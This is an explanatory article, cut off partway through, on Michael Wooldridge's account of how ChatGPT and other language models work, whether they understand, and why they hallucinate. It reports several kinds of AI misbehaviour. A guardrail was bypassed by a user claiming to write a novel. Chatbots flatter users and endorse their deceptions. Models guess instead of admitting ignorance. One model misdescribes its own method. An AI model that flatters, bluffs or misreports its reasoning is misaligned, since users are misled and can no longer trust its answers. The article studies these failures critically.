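# Michael Wooldridge's views on the reliability and privacy of ChatGPT and other large language models

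## Who Wooldridge is and how he explains ChatGPT

Michael Wooldridge (born 1966) is a British computer scientist and the Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Oxford. Since 2023 he has used lectures, television appearances and interviews to teach the British public about ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. He says that a chatbot predicts text and has no mind, that it makes mistakes that sound right, and that people should not tell it anything personal.

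ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program made up of many simple connected units loosely modeled on nerve cells.

Wooldridge made his name in multi-agent systems, the field that studies how AI systems interact with one another, rather than in language models. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Michael Wooldridge FREng* counts him among the field's founders. His background is in symbolic AI, an older tradition that tried to write knowledge and reasoning into machines explicitly. Language models succeeded through a different approach, and he has said that he would rather the advances had come from core science than from more data and computing power.

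Wooldridge's public standing rests as much on teaching as on research. According to the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), in 2023 he became specialist adviser to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models and presented the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, a science series for young people broadcast by the BBC. He wrote two popular introductions to AI, in 2018 and 2020. The Royal Society gave him its 2025 Michael Faraday Prize, which rewards scientists for explaining their subject to lay people, and elected him a Fellow in May 2026.

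### The statements in order

These are the main occasions on which he has spoken to the public about language models, or about AI more broadly, since 2023:

- 2023, ahead of the Christmas Lectures: he gave The Guardian an interview. As Fox News' *Voters address concerns surrounding artificial intelligence* relates, he was not losing sleep over the growth of AI but did worry about software that watches an employee's every move. Jim Al-Khalili also interviewed him that year for the BBC's *The Life Scientific*.
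- 6 December 2023: he gave the Turing Lecture on the future of generative AI, his fullest explanation of how ChatGPT works. It includes an early version of his privacy advice.
- December 2023, before the Christmas Lecture of the 12th: in an interview with the publisher Elsevier, *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, he compared language models to "weird things beamed down to Earth". He thought people overstated the existential threat from AI and understated the harm it could already do.
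- From 26 December 2023: the BBC broadcast the three Christmas Lectures, under the title *The Truth about AI*.
- 18 February 2026: he gave the Faraday Prize Lecture, *This is not the AI we were promised*, at the Royal Society in London.
- 10 March 2026: New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2026), ran a radio item on his warning that commercial pressure could lead to a major AI disaster and derail the industry.

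Two recordings of the Turing Lecture are online. The Royal Institution posted *What's the future for generative AI?* (2023) on 19 December, with a note that it was filmed there on 6 December. The Alan Turing Institute posted *The Turing Lectures* (2023) on 21 December.

The two recordings almost certainly show the same evening. In a full transcript on the language-learning site VoiceTube, the host, Hari Sood of the Turing Institute, places the event at the Royal Institution and says the Christmas Lecture will follow there ten days later. Wooldridge jokes that Google DeepMind has announced its Gemini model just before his talk to upstage him, and Google did announce Gemini on 6 December 2023. Both recordings can therefore be given that date and venue, whatever day they went online.

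### A very large autocomplete

Wooldridge explains ChatGPT by comparing it to predictive text on a phone. If he types "I'm going to be" to his wife, his phone suggests "late" or "in the pub", because those are the most likely continuations based on his earlier messages to her. He told the Turing Lecture audience that GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in June 2020, and its successor ChatGPT do the same thing, but that "the difference is scale."

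The process starts with training data, the text from which a model learns. In the VoiceTube transcript, Wooldridge describes how a program visits a web page, copies the plain text, then follows every link and does the same on those pages. The collected text includes government regulations, advertising brochures and the minutes of university meetings. Before training begins, software splits this text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. Each token is a word or a piece of a word.

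Wooldridge introduces the network's training task with an example from face recognition. The trainer shows the network a photograph of Alan Turing together with the desired output, the words "Alan Turing", and repeats this with many other pairs. Somebody has to label all those photographs, but ordinary text needs no labelling because every passage contains its own answers. In the sentence "Churchill became prime minister in 1940", for example, the first five words are the input and "1940" is the desired output. Each earlier word can also be used as a desired output in the same way.

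Training then means adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that store whatever it has learned, until it produces the desired outputs. Wooldridge told his audience that a parameter is roughly a neuron or a connection between neurons; more exactly, most parameters set the strength of a connection. For each exercise, the training program checks how much probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. It then works out which way to change each parameter to raise that probability, and moves them all slightly in that direction. Wooldridge puts the mathematics at "beginning graduate level or advanced high school level", and the difficulty is the enormous amount of it.

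To write, the trained model gives every token in its vocabulary a score based on the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds.

Wooldridge spares his listeners the arithmetic, but it is short. Suppose that after "I'm going to be" only three candidates matter, and that the network scores "late" at 4, "in" at 2 and "early" at 1. (The scores are invented; a real model scores tens of thousands of tokens.) Softmax raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total:

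probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all candidates

The three powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives "late" a probability of about 84%, "in" about 11% and "early" about 4%. If the program draws "in", the network then has to continue "I'm going to be in", where "the" and later "pub" will score well. Because the program draws words by chance, the same question can get different answers, and one unlikely word can change the rest of a reply.

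Developers can control how random the draw is by dividing all the scores by a number, called the temperature, before applying the formula. A temperature of 0.5 makes the scores 8, 4 and 2, which raises the probability of "late" to 98%. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 63%.

The same figures can illustrate a training step. Suppose the message in the training data continued with "in", to which the network had given a probability of only 11%. The standard rule adjusts each token's score in proportion to the gap between the actual outcome and the network's prediction, so the score for "in" rises in proportion to 0.89, while the scores for "late" and "early" fall in proportion to 0.84 and 0.04. The rule compares the prediction only with the token that came next in the text, so the truth of the sentence doesn't affect the adjustment.

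### The numbers behind GPT-3

Wooldridge says GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on "something like 500 billion words" of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model by Tom Brown and colleagues, gives the same parameter count.

The second needs a small correction. Brown and colleagues list five collections of text: 410 billion tokens of web pages from the Common Crawl archive, 19 billion from another set of web pages, 67 billion from two collections of books and 3 billion from Wikipedia. These total 499 billion tokens. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so the total is nearer 375 billion words. The training run processed only 300 billion tokens, including some passages several times and others not at all. OpenAI also filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl down to 570 gigabytes, so it did not use what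 Wooldridge called "the whole of the World Wide Web".

None of this weakens his point, and one of his comparisons greatly understates the amount of training text. He said that a person reading a thousand words an hour would need more than a thousand years to read it all. At that pace, 500 billion words would take about 57,000 years without sleep.

Wooldridge's comparison with the brain makes GPT-3 seem closer to the brain in scale than it is. He said its 175 billion parameters were not far off, in order of magnitude, from the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, though he warned that the two are not the same thing. Most parameters belong to connections, so it is fairer to compare them with the brain's connections. Wooldridge says one neuron can connect to up to 8,000 others, which allows for nearly 700 trillion connections, about 4,000 times the number of parameters in GPT-3.

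Wooldridge also points out that size alone would not have been enough. GPT-3 uses the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. He names its attention mechanism as the key innovation but declines to explain it. In outline, the mechanism lets the network calculate, for each token, how much weight to give each earlier token, so a name at the start of a paragraph can affect the choice of a pronoun near the end. A phone's suggestions, by contrast, usually depend on the last few words.

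Wooldridge said that no British or American university could build such a large model from scratch, because training took supercomputers worth tens of millions of dollars and ran for months. As a doctoral student in the late 1980s, he had done state-of-the-art AI research on a desktop computer that he shared with the rest of his office.

### What autocomplete leaves out

In the Turing Lecture, Wooldridge called ChatGPT a "polished and improved version of GPT3" and "basically the same technology". This understates how much the polishing matters. Developers add at least three things to a plain text predictor: fine-tuning, training by reward on problems with checkable answers, and access to tools such as web search, though of these only the tools come up in the lecture.

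Fine-tuning is further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A plain predictor given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because lists of quiz questions look like that. Developers first train the model on good answers that people have written, then have people compare pairs of the model's answers and say which is better. A second network learns to predict those preferences, and the training program adjusts the first model's parameters so that its answers score higher.

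Fine-tuning can matter more than size. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. "The difference is scale" is a good description of the gap between a phone and GPT-3, but a poor description of the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

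Wooldridge comes closest to discussing this stage when he describes guardrails, the checks that companies put on what goes into a model and what comes out. In the VoiceTube transcript he recalls that GPT-3 offered a user five foolproof ways to murder his wife. After a fix, it offered them again to someone who claimed to be writing a novel. He guessed that the guardrail was a simple "if statement" in the program, the equivalent of gaffer tape on an engine. Companies do use separate filters, but much of a modern chatbot's tendency to refuse requests comes from fine-tuning, so it is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned.

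Wooldridge has explained training by reward, but not as part of how chatbots work. His second Christmas Lecture covered it alongside chess and Go, according to the University of Oxford's *2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures*, and Smith (2024) recalls in *The Truth about AI* that a dog helped demonstrate it. Its large-scale use in language models became public later, with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Developers give a model a mathematics problem or a programming task and let it make many attempts. An automatic checker marks each result, and training raises the probability of the tokens that led to correct ones. The model still produces one token at a time, but the probabilities it assigns now reflect which attempts succeeded as well as what people tend to write.

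That is a real change to the autocomplete picture, but he could hardly have covered it in the Turing Lecture, which came earlier. His emphasis had changed little by 2026. *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), published by his own college, Hertford, reports that he contrasted language models, which work mainly by matching patterns in vast datasets, with "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer works out a precise and reliable answer to a well-defined problem.

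In 2023, Wooldridge expected "augmented large language models", which would hand specialised tasks to specialised software, to arrive within a couple of years. OpenAI had already started to connect ChatGPT to a web browser and a code interpreter in March 2023.

The mechanism fits his account. When asked to multiply 4,871 by 392, the model predicts text in an agreed format that serves as a request for a calculator. Ordinary software recognises the request, does the calculation and inserts the result, 1,909,432, into the text. The model then continues predicting from text that contains the right number. Web search works the same way, except that the software inserts passages from web pages. Wooldridge did not find the arrangement "terribly elegant", but he thought it would be very useful. A chatbot with a search tool can look something up before it answers, which the plain predictor in his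 lecture could not do.

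## Whether predicting text amounts to understanding

Wooldridge moves quickly from how a chatbot works to what it lacks. In the Elsevier interview *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, he called ChatGPT "just a statistical algorithm" and two sentences later said there was "no 'mind' there at all". In a single answer in Lab News' *Looking under the hood of AI*, an interview from around the time of the 2023 Christmas Lectures, he said that ChatGPT is "doing nothing more than predicting what you want to hear", that it "doesn't understand the world you're in", and that its user is "not interacting with a conscious entity".

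ChatGPT being a statistical predictor, not understanding, and not being conscious are three separate claims. The first is about its mechanism, the second about its abilities, and the third about whether it feels anything. An insect may well feel something while understanding very little, and a machine might understand algebra without feeling anything.

Wooldridge also argued differently in the two interviews. He told Elsevier that anyone who sees how the program works will realise there is no mind in it. His argument to Lab News, which does not depend on the first, was that ChatGPT does not understand the user's world or mood "because it's never experienced either".

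Hardly anyone disputes that a chatbot is a statistical predictor, since it generates every reply from probabilities over the next token. People disagree about whether it is just a predictor or also understands text. Saying that it predicts "what you want to hear" is looser, and describes fine-tuning on people's preferences better than it describes plain text prediction.

### The siblings and the Tesla

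Wooldridge's best-known evidence comes from the Turing Lecture, where he began by praising GPT-3. He said that before June 2020 no AI system could do much with common-sense questions, but GPT-3 could. It correctly answered a question about whether a sister can be taller than her brother, although nobody had trained it on the idea of "taller than". Researchers call such abilities emergent, and Wooldridge admitted that he didn't know where this one came from.

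According to notes on the Alan Turing Institute recording, GPT-3 then answered incorrectly when asked whether two siblings can each be taller than the other. It also placed north on the left of a map. The sibling question is a good test because it requires no factual knowledge, only the logic that if Anna is taller than Ben, Ben can't be taller than Anna. A system that gets only the first question right lacks the full concept of "taller than", which is evidence against understanding but has no bearing on consciousness.

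But GPT-3 was already old by the time of the lecture. OpenAI had released GPT-4 nine months earlier, in March 2023, and GPT-4 and its successors answer the sibling question easily. Their success on this question proves little, because the lecture has been online since December 2023 and later models may have trained on a discussion of it.

The original failure may also show less than it seems to, because a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. Slides on the National Academies website, which draw on work by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, describe a test in which GPT-3 was asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. It replied October 2016. When the prompt first stated that nonsense questions would get the reply "Nonsense", GPT-3 gave that reply to the same question. The network could separate sense from nonsense, at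 least here, but by default it answered as if the question made sense.

Wooldridge's other example is a Tesla whose onboard AI misidentified objects on the road in a situation outside its training data. Neural networks are usually said to interpolate well and extrapolate badly. A curve fitted to measurements between 0 and 10 will probably be accurate at 5 but may be wildly wrong at 50. A human driver can often make sense of a scene unlike any they have seen before.

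The example concerns a vision system, so it applies to language models only by analogy. The distinction is also harder to apply than it sounds. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun showed that when data has hundreds of dimensions, as images and text do, almost every new example falls outside the region that the training examples enclose. In that strict sense, a network that correctly processes a new photograph is already extrapolating. The important question is how far it can extrapolate, which has to be measured.

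### The Faraday lecture

By February 2026 the siblings were no longer a good example, and Wooldridge made a broader argument. According to the abstract on the Royal Society website, systems like ChatGPT "manifestly fail many of the most basic tests of rational intelligence". People had expected AI to be "remorselessly logical" but got something "comically suggestible".

Wooldridge compares pattern matching with algorithmic intelligence, using route planning as a simple example. Given a map with distances, a textbook algorithm is proven to always find the shortest route and gives the same answer every time, while pattern matching has no such guarantee.

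Hertford College reports that Wooldridge named three failings of large language models. They are often inconsistent, they struggle to revise their beliefs coherently when they receive new information, and they are disembodied, with no awareness of time or the state of the world.

The complaint about belief revision is easiest to understand given his background in symbolic AI. Some symbolic programs record which conclusions rest on which premises. If a user tells such a program that a meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, it withdraws every conclusion it drew from the old date. A chatbot keeps no such record. The correction is just more text, and the mistaken statement stays in the conversation, where it still affects the probabilities of the next token. As for time, a model's parameters stop changing when training ends, and the model has today's date only if other software puts it in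 the prompt.

Inconsistency and poor belief revision are evidence against rationality, which is narrower than understanding. People also contradict themselves and cling to discredited beliefs, and nobody concludes that they understand nothing. Lacking a body is the more serious objection, because it supports the argument from experience.

### Running a program by hand

Wooldridge also co-authored *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether language models can follow an algorithm. The researchers gave six models short programs and asked what each program would return. The models had no interpreter (the software that runs code), so they had to work out the result in text.

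One of the easy programs sets a0 to −1, a1 to 0 and a2 to −6. It then adds a2 to a1, copies a2 into a0, subtracts a0 from itself, copies a0 into a1 and subtracts a2 from a0. Anyone who tracks each step carefully gets final values of 6, 0 and −6.

Most tests used three runs of 30 programs. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were reliable on programs of this sort that were 10 to 50 lines long. GPT-3.5 was somewhat worse, and the other three models failed even on short programs. With nested loops, where one instruction repeats inside another, accuracy dropped most when the number of steps grew faster than the square of the input.

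Some of the errors look like those Wooldridge's account predicts. One list of 30 numbers contained 58 four times, but the model's sorted version contained it only three times. The researchers suspect that the model skipped the fourth 58 because another one in a row was so improbable as text. They also slightly changed five well-known routines so that each returned a different result. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were accurate on the familiar versions but much less so on the altered ones.

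The paper's most dramatic result, a score of zero for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a rewritten bubble sort, is less convincing. Bubble sort orders a list by swapping neighbours. La Malfa and colleagues describe the new lines as a more convoluted swap, but as printed they don't swap the numbers. The first line replaces the left number with the larger of the two, and the second then uses that new value, so the list 3, 5 becomes 5, 5. If the answers were marked against what the code really returns, as described in the paper's method, a model that answered 5, 3 was marked wrong for assuming that the lines perform a swap, which the researchers seem to have assumed too.

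Some shortcuts may not count against the models. GPT-4 beat Llama 3 on deep loops while writing much less, which the paper attributes to pattern matching. A programmer who sees a loop that adds 2 ten times will also write 20 without working through the steps, and most people would call that understanding the loop.

The paper takes its results as evidence that language models are "not even" Chinese rooms. In the Chinese room, John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions perfectly by following a rule book. Searle argued that following rules flawlessly isn't understanding. If he was right, a model's mistakes in following rules can't show that it lacks understanding. The experiments measure reliability, and their results are direct evidence against algorithmic intelligence in the models of 2024.

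*Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber et al., 2025), a follow-up that Wooldridge co-wrote, tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on code and on equivalent puzzles in plain English, such as people exchanging goods. Scores on the two versions mostly rose and fell together, so the models' difficulties aren't specific to code. Wooldridge and his colleagues again concluded that the models' abilities were fairly strong but fragile. On one task, where only some of the lines affected the answer, GPT-4o did well on short programs but fell to zero on long ones.

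None of those models was a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate working before it answers. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models on 427 programs, with 12 inputs per program, and accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%. The programs came from two widely used public benchmarks, so the models' familiarity with them may have helped.

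Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided that problem with a task that nobody could memorise. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers, then a sequence of words, and has to keep a running total. Long tasks of this kind punish tiny error rates. If each step succeeds with probability p, then t steps in a row succeed with probability p^t, and the chance of a perfect run falls to one half at

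t = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

A model that is right 99% of the time on each step can complete about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can complete about 693. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

The study is also relevant to Wooldridge's point about belief revision. Ordinary models made more mistakes when the conversation contained their own earlier mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning models didn't show the effect.

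*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) describes a harder test, which uses unfamiliar rules. Its benchmark, *PLSemanticsBench*, gives models formal rules for how a programming language behaves and checks whether they apply them step by step. Most models failed entirely over long runs, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently handled them. So in late 2025, Wooldridge's charge of pattern matching still held for most models when the rules were unfamiliar.

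In principle, next-token prediction can execute an algorithm exactly, given a prompt built for the purpose and as many steps as the computation needs. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple rewriting system known to be able to carry out any computation. The researchers put the system's rules in a prompt and checked that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the right output in each of the 1,857 situations that can arise. With randomness switched off, getting every step right guarantees that the whole computation is correct. They got the same result with a Llama 4 model. In everyday use, however, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models still have difficulty keeping track of changing values, and suggests that the remedy may be better prompts or training data.

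### Hinton's reply

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, rejects the argument that chatbots lack understanding because of how they work. In an October 2023 interview on the American programme *60 Minutes*, he agreed that chatbots are only trying to predict the next word, but said that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences".

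He had asked GPT-4 how the owner of a house with white, blue and yellow rooms could have them all white in two years, given that yellow paint fades to white within a year. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones. To predict that answer, a network must have something that functions as knowledge of fading and deadlines.

Natural selection, for comparison, "trained" human brains only for survival and reproduction, yet they came to understand geometry. Knowing what a training goal rewards does not tell us what develops inside the system to earn that reward. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further, holding that prediction "may be the whole story" of intelligence (Goodall, 2026, *Is AI really ‘intelligent’?*).

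Hinton's argument has a gap, however, because a predictor needs understanding only where simpler methods fail, and the code experiments with altered routines show that models do use simpler methods. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether a model is using understanding or a simpler method in a given case.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it writes rhyming verse. They gave the model a line that ended in "grab it", and it added a line ending in "rabbit". Internal features that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", so the chosen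 rhyme was shaping the words that came before it.

The model can still be described as a predictor after this finding, since it produced the words one token at a time. But the finding undermines Wooldridge's remark to Elsevier that an AI "doesn't contemplate your question", if contemplating means working something out before answering. Another finding from the same study fits his view better. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked for its method, however, it described carrying the one, as taught at school. The researchers said their technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

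Mathematics poses a stronger challenge to the claim about understanding. Google DeepMind announced in July 2025 that an advanced version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The contest's graders scored its work at the gold-medal standard. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language and kept to the pupils' time limit.

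The problems were new, so the model couldn't simply have copied the proofs from its training data. An olympiad proof also has to hold at every step, and one that merely sounds right earns few marks. If this is pattern matching, the patterns include much of what people rely on to find a proof, and it is hard to say what "pattern matching" is meant to exclude. Wooldridge's supporters could fairly reply that olympiad problems draw on a familiar stock of techniques, and that Google had given the model good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints, but pupils prepare in much the same way. The result is strong evidence against any claim that text predictors can't reason, though it has no bearing on whether they feel anything.

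### The argument from experience

Wooldridge's other argument, about contact with the world, is less weakened by this evidence. Such contact matters least in mathematics, where people can understand a forty-dimensional shape without ever having touched one. It may matter more for understanding grief or the smell of a kitchen.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the classic version of the argument that predicting text isn't understanding in 2020. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two stranded people send each other. It can keep up small talk indefinitely. Then one of the islanders, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, and Bender and Koller argue that it couldn't give useful help, because it couldn't learn what the words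 refer to from the form of the messages alone. The British Academy's *Natural language and artificial intelligence* (2026) introduces a lecture that makes a related distinction between the systems that support meaning and reasoning and the mechanisms that predict text.

The octopus thought experiment has proved a poor forecast of how chatbots behave, since they give sensible advice about bears. Its account of meaning is harder to refute, because a chatbot's knowledge of bears depends on people who met them. Current models also learn from images and sound, which weakens the comparison, though a photograph is still a record of someone else's encounter. Wooldridge made a narrower claim to Lab News. He said that ChatGPT doesn't understand how its user is feeling on the day, which is right whenever the user hasn't given it any sign.

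"Experience" can mean contact with the world or feeling, and only feeling has to do with consciousness. A robot with cameras has contact with the world but may feel nothing. In the Turing Lecture, Wooldridge described subjective experience as central to consciousness, acknowledged that nobody knows how the brain produces it, and argued that GPT models have no personal point of view from which to experience anything. Hinton disagrees here too, and thinks that chatbots that process images can already have subjective experiences. By this he means roughly that a system can report how its perception has gone wrong, which is less than most people mean by the term.

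No result in code, verse or mathematics can settle that disagreement. What a chatbot says about itself can't settle it either, because its training data is full of people's descriptions of their feelings, and a good predictor would produce the same descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

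## Why chatbots state falsehoods and why people believe them

In the Turing Lecture, Wooldridge described errors a language model made when writing about him. According to notes on the Alan Turing Institute recording, the model confused him with a BBC broadcaster and an Australian health minister, both called Michael Wooldridge. It also incorrectly wrote that he had taken his first degree at Cambridge.

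The name mix-up and the Cambridge claim are different kinds of mistake. In the mix-up, the model attached information about a real broadcaster and a real minister to the wrong man. Wooldridge explained the Cambridge claim by saying that the training data contained many biographies of professors at Oxford and Cambridge, and the model produced what such biographies usually contain. "Cambridge" is a likely word after "he studied at", whoever the professor is.

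Researchers call an error like this a hallucination, a false statement that a model produces as fluently and confidently as a true one. Wooldridge thought the error was dangerous because it was plausible. Cambridge fits what readers know about an Oxford professor, so hardly anyone would think to check it, and he noticed only because the biography was his own.

Wooldridge also warned that anyone who uses a chatbot for something serious has to check its facts, and that this can take as much effort as writing the text oneself. The effort depends on the task. A programmer can often test a short piece of code in seconds, but checking fifty claims in a biography means finding sources for each, which is most of the work of writing the biography.

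### Facts that follow no pattern

Three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech explain these errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

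A model can learn spelling from its training data because spelling has patterns. Birthdays have no such patterns, so text about other people doesn't help a model work out Kalai's birthday. A model learns Einstein's birthday because it appears often, but many people's birthdays appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or never.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of similar questions will concern birthdays missing from the data. The training text usually gives a date and seldom contains "I don't know", so a model that imitates it answers these questions with a date too, which is almost always wrong.

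Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the error rate of a plain text predictor, before fine-tuning. For N training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2 ÷ (number of possible wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − calibration error

A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.5%. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 1.5%. If 20% of the facts appear once, the predictor's error rate on such questions must therefore be at least 18% minus its calibration error, which measures how far its probabilities differ from the actual frequencies. Training tends to make the calibration error small.

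The proof compares writing with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. Roughly, a predictor's error rate when writing is at least twice the rate at which it would missort an even mix of truths and random falsehoods. For birthdays it has never seen, it can only guess, so it would missort half the statements. Doubling that gives an error rate of about 100%, so nearly every date it writes will be wrong.

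This supports Wooldridge's account of the Cambridge error but not his emphasis on autocomplete. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce words one at a time. Their proof covers any system that closely imitates the distribution of its training text, whether or not it predicts the next word.

Some errors have other causes, and better models can fix them. In each of ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it processes text as tokens rather than letters. The reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Reasoning can't supply a birthday that was never in the training data, though a web search might. Models also copy some falsehoods from the web.

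The pattern for rare facts appears in tests as well as in theory. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, so any description of one is invented. The models behaved much as they did with nonexistent concepts when asked about rare ones.

### Why guessing pays

Fine-tuning could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests companies use to judge their models discourage that answer. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

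They propose telling the model in advance that errors cost points. Suppose it is 60% confident of an answer. When errors cost nothing, a guess earns 0.6 points on average. If each error costs 3 points, the average is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and "I don't know", which scores zero, is the better answer. In general, a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence is above t. A penalty of 3 therefore sets the bar at 75%. (The paper prints 2 for that case, but its own formula gives 3.)

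Wooldridge wants models to admit ignorance. According to the abstract of his 2026 Faraday lecture on the Royal Society website, they "simply don't know, and can't tell, what is true and what isn't" and have no sense of the limits of their knowledge. This describes the models' answers better than their internal workings. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that a model's internal activity carries signals of whether a statement is correct. They also reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Models already contain much of the information they need to admit ignorance, and training could reward them for using it.

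Hallucinations are not inevitable either. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers that replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But it would be of little use, so companies have to choose how much usefulness to give up for fewer errors.

### How reliable the best models are

Some newer tests penalize errors. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience, which deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. Only three of the models in its first round scored above zero. Models have improved a great deal since, so that result is a poor guide to those of late 2026.

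*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, which measures consistency. The test gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

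The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variations. Much of the drop follows from arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of getting four independent answers right. The best consistency score was 92%, which Faisal attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. His statement that the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time" is misleading, because the 8% counts question families in which the model was not consistently right, and it gets far fewer individual answers wrong.

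These figures support Wooldridge's point, reported by Hertford College, that systems capable of remarkable things can fail unpredictably. They also suggest how overtrust, or relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants, might develop, since someone who tries a chatbot on a few easy questions will probably see no errors. But the figures don't measure how often chatbots err in ordinary use, because Google's researchers wrote the original questions to be easy for people and kept only those that at least one of five models had failed. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

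### What people want to hear

Wooldridge's remark that ChatGPT predicts what its user wants to hear applies mainly to fine-tuned models. A model trained only to predict text may well agree with a false belief in a question too, but only because the texts in its training data often continue in the way they began. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, can become much stronger when developers train a model on people's preferences.

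The separation isn't complete. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models repeated users' political views back to them before any training by reward. But reward can add a lot to this tendency. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that held sycophancy in check.

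Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers as better and placed more trust in the model that gave them. Training models on such ratings will tend to make them more sycophantic.

People also like to hear certainty. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human graders often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. This helps explain why fine-tuning hasn't eliminated hallucinations. It doesn't explain the Cambridge error, since Wooldridge didn't want to be told that he went there.

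### The teenager with symptoms

In the 2023 Elsevier interview *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, Wooldridge imagined a teenager who is too embarrassed to see a doctor, asks a chatbot instead and gets poor advice. He expected responsible companies to decline medical questions, but thought users could get around such guardrails and that other companies wouldn't bother to add them. He predicted that "people will die as a consequence."

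The best test of the general worry comes from Wooldridge's own university. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a persistent headache. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

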